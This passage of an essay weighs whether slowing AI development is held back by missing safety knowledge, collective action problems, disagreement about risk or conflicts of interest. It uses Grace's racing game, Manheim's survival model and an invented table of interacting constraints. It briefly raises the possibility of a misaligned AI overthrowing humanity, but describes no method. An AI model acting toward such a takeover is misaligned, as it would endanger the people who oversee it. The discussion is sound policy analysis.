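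Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty says that catastrophe is the most likely outcome no matter who builds superintelligence. If they are right, an agreement to stop development would only give researchers more time, because they would still have to learn how to make such systems safe.

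Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless conclude that stopping together is essential, since nobody can count on finding the answer before somebody builds the system. In The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, Yudkowsky says he would call the book a success if it helped bring about an effective treaty to shut AI down, and that anything less would be a "sad little consolation prize". Campaigning for a treaty is consistent with blaming a lack of knowledge, because the most important constraint may be very hard to loosen, and it can then make sense to work on another.

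A review in Lawfare says the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what would happen before anyone built the first superhuman system. How hard alignment is also determines how much collective action matters:

- If alignment is cheap and doesn't make systems less useful, companies will adopt it for their own sake, and there is little need for an agreement to prevent accidents.
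- If it is possible but expensive or slow, each company is tempted to leave it out, and the collective action problem is at its worst.
- If nobody can achieve it in time, no company gains by finishing first. Companies that understood this would stop, so the main difficulty would be convincing them.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, noticed in 2019 that researchers were making different assumptions about how much it would cost to make AI safe. In a small sample of unpublished documents he had seen, AI governance researchers seemed to assume that developers could make safe and competitive AI at a reasonable cost, so they concentrated on preventing a race in which developers spent too little on safety. Some technical researchers doubted that any feasible amount of spending would be enough, which would mean that the world had to limit or stop development. An agreement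 that every company must spend a fifth of its budget on safety would be useful if the governance researchers were right, but nearly useless if the technical researchers' doubts were justified.

Faster safety research can make an agreement to pace AI development easier to sustain, and pacing gives safety researchers more time. But they may learn little during a long halt if they need to experiment on more advanced systems than the agreement allows.

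### Disagreement that looks like free riding

Some companies may race because they think the danger is small. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) uses a simple game to show how much the decision to race depends on this belief. Each of two players can build powerful AI, which lowers the builder's payoff by 1. If only one builds it and all goes well, that player takes 10 from the other. But if anyone builds it, there is some chance of a disaster in which both players each lose 10.

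With no chance of disaster, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both players build. When disaster is certain, neither does. When the chance is 50 per cent, a player can expect these payoffs:

| | Other player builds | Other player does not |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Do not build | −10 | 0 |

This is an assurance game, because each player does best by copying the other. In general, if p is the chance of disaster, a player that builds alone expects 9 − 20p, which is above zero only when p is below 45 per cent. If the other player builds, building brings −1 − 10p and holding back brings −10, so building is better when p is below 90 per cent. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma below 45 per cent and an assurance game between 45 and 90 per cent. Above 90 per cent, neither player would build, whatever the other did.

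Grace stresses that she made up the payoffs, and that human extinction would be far more than ten times as bad as the cost of building AI. If a disaster lowered each player's payoff by 100 instead of 10, building alone would be worthwhile only if the chance of disaster were below about 8 per cent. The upper cutoff would stay at 90 per cent. In a survey Grace cites, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5 to 10 per cent. With these payoffs, two companies with ordinary views about the risk could disagree about which game they were in.

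If the danger were great enough, people might need only good information to coordinate. Grace compares this to eating sand, which almost nobody does even though no treaty forbids it. She also lists valuable technologies that people have held back. Many countries have barely pursued human cloning or genetic modification of people, though she knows of no explicit agreement between them. The US Food and Drug Administration prevented human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. These cases show that people sometimes resist economic pressure, but none of these technologies offered a few companies as much money as AI does.

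Some opponents of a slowdown dispute the case for it rather than free riding on other people's caution. Marc Andreessen, a backer of Leading the Future, argued in 2023 that AI would not develop a will of its own and that society should adopt it as fast as possible. The same year, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody could predict where AI would lead, that extinction was one remote possibility among many, and that people should go ahead. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* says that Yudkowsky and Soares support an extraordinary claim with thought experiments and unexamined premises.

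One way to distinguish disagreement from free riding is to ask whether a person would hold back if every rival verifiably did so. Hassabis and Amodei have said they would favour a joint pause, but someone who thinks faster development is better for everyone would presumably refuse, and only evidence about the danger might persuade them.

Yudkowsky and Soares also put a lot of weight on what leaders believe. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the book's website, they say that leaders who expected AI to kill them and their children would sincerely keep a treaty and help enforce it. For them, the open question is whether leaders will come to believe this. They still want monitoring, in case some countries remain reckless.

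If everyone learned the true size of the risk, the effect would depend on how large it is. In Grace's game, players would not build if the risk were very high. If it were in the middle range, they would still need to trust each other. If it were very low, learning this might lead cautious companies to race. People who say that beliefs are the main obstacle usually assume that the danger is extreme.

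Expectations about cooperation also matter because, as Critch pointed out to Christiano, they can be self-fulfilling. A company that learns how often its rivals have broken promises may stop keeping its own, which makes the rivals trust it less.

### Those who gain from the race

Some people may understand the danger and still prefer an AI race to a slowdown. *The current AI strategic landscape*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a contest between the public and experts on one side and corporations and governments on the other. If that is right, AI development is partly a conflict of interest rather than a collective action problem, because a slowdown would leave some people worse off.

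Slowing AI development would also hurt people who aren't rich. A comment under *Trying for five minutes on AI strategy* predicts that AI safety will become politically polarised because a slowdown would hurt both companies and people who benefit from existing AI. Grace notes that a delay might matter little to future generations but could deprive people alive today of their chance at a much longer life. Someone with a fatal illness might reasonably accept more risk than a healthy person would.

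If AI companies lost their political influence, Congress would probably find it easier to pass AI laws. But most voters would still care more about the economy than about AI, and US policymakers would still worry about China. Removing the influence of those who gain from the AI race would therefore help most with domestic laws.

Compensation could sometimes turn a conflict of interest back into a collective action problem. As in Coase's argument, the public could pay the companies to slow down if the delay would benefit the public more than it would cost the companies, but the public would have to raise the money despite free riding. Many people would also object to paying companies to stop endangering them, and no payment would satisfy someone who wanted power for its own sake.

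### Is human coordination nearly good enough?

Wei Dai also asked why people's ability to coordinate seemed to be within a factor of ten of what AI safety required, rather than far above or below it. The risk researcher David Manheim suggested that this was a selection effect. Humanity has survived world wars, nuclear standoffs and the threat of biological warfare. One of these would probably have destroyed it if it were much worse at coordinating, and there would have been fewer close calls if it were much better. Easier crises are also more common than very hard ones, so people are likely to face several that they can only just handle before one that they can't.

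Manheim offered a simple model in which a new danger arises every year, and the ability needed to survive it follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The chances of surviving 80 such years are as follows:

| Ability to coordinate | Chance of surviving one year | Chance of surviving 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | About 1 in a million |
| 2 | 97.7% | 16% |
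| 3 | 99.9% | 90% |

Manheim wrote that a civilisation with an ability "in the low single digits" would probably be dead already. That is too pessimistic under his own assumptions, since an ability of 3 is usually enough to survive. His general point still holds, because the model rules out very low abilities.

But only survivors can ask the question, so survival alone is weak evidence of skill. Manheim acknowledged that he had not worked through this difficulty. Another participant suggested more simply that people's ability to coordinate can't be far below what is needed, because people who couldn't work together at all would never have built AI. A third rejected the premise and thought people needed much better coordination than they had.

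Nobody has measured how well people can coordinate or how much coordination steering AI requires, so the two may not be as close as they appear. If they are close, a modest improvement in treaties or verification could be enough, but if people are far short of what they need, the same improvement might change nothing.

### When the limits interact

The test for a binding constraint works best when each limit has its own separate effect. For AI, the effects overlap. Suppose that avoiding a disaster requires somebody to find a safe method in time and everyone to use it. Suppose also that the danger is in the middle range, where companies that recognise it will slow down only if they can trust one another. With invented numbers, the results might be as follows:

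| What changes | Safe method found in time | Everyone uses it | Disaster avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Companies recognise the danger but can't make agreements | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Companies can make agreements but think the danger is small | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Companies recognise the danger and can make agreements | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Researchers are certain to find a method, and nothing else changes | 100% | 40% | 40% |
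| All of these improve | 100% | 90% | 90% |

Neither recognising the danger nor being able to make agreements helps on its own here. Under the test, neither would therefore count as a binding constraint, even though having both raises the chance of avoiding disaster from 12 to 54 per cent. Missing knowledge looks like the binding constraint because it is the only limit whose removal helps on its own.

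The answer changes once companies recognise the danger. Being able to make agreements then adds 42 percentage points, while being certain to have a method adds 28. But if slowing down raised the chance of finding a method to only 40 per cent, instead of 60, agreements would add 24 points, and having a method would again matter more. The ranking therefore depends on how much researchers could learn in the extra time, which nobody knows.

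The idea of a binding constraint can therefore be useful for a particular group at a particular time, but it makes little sense for steering AI as a whole. The heads of several leading AI companies say that they see the danger and want to slow down together. If they mean it, collective action is probably what limits them most. President Trump has called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, so making agreements easier to reach would probably not lead his administration to seek a halt. If the United States and China did agree to a halt, its length would depend mainly on how quickly researchers learned to make more advanced systems safe.
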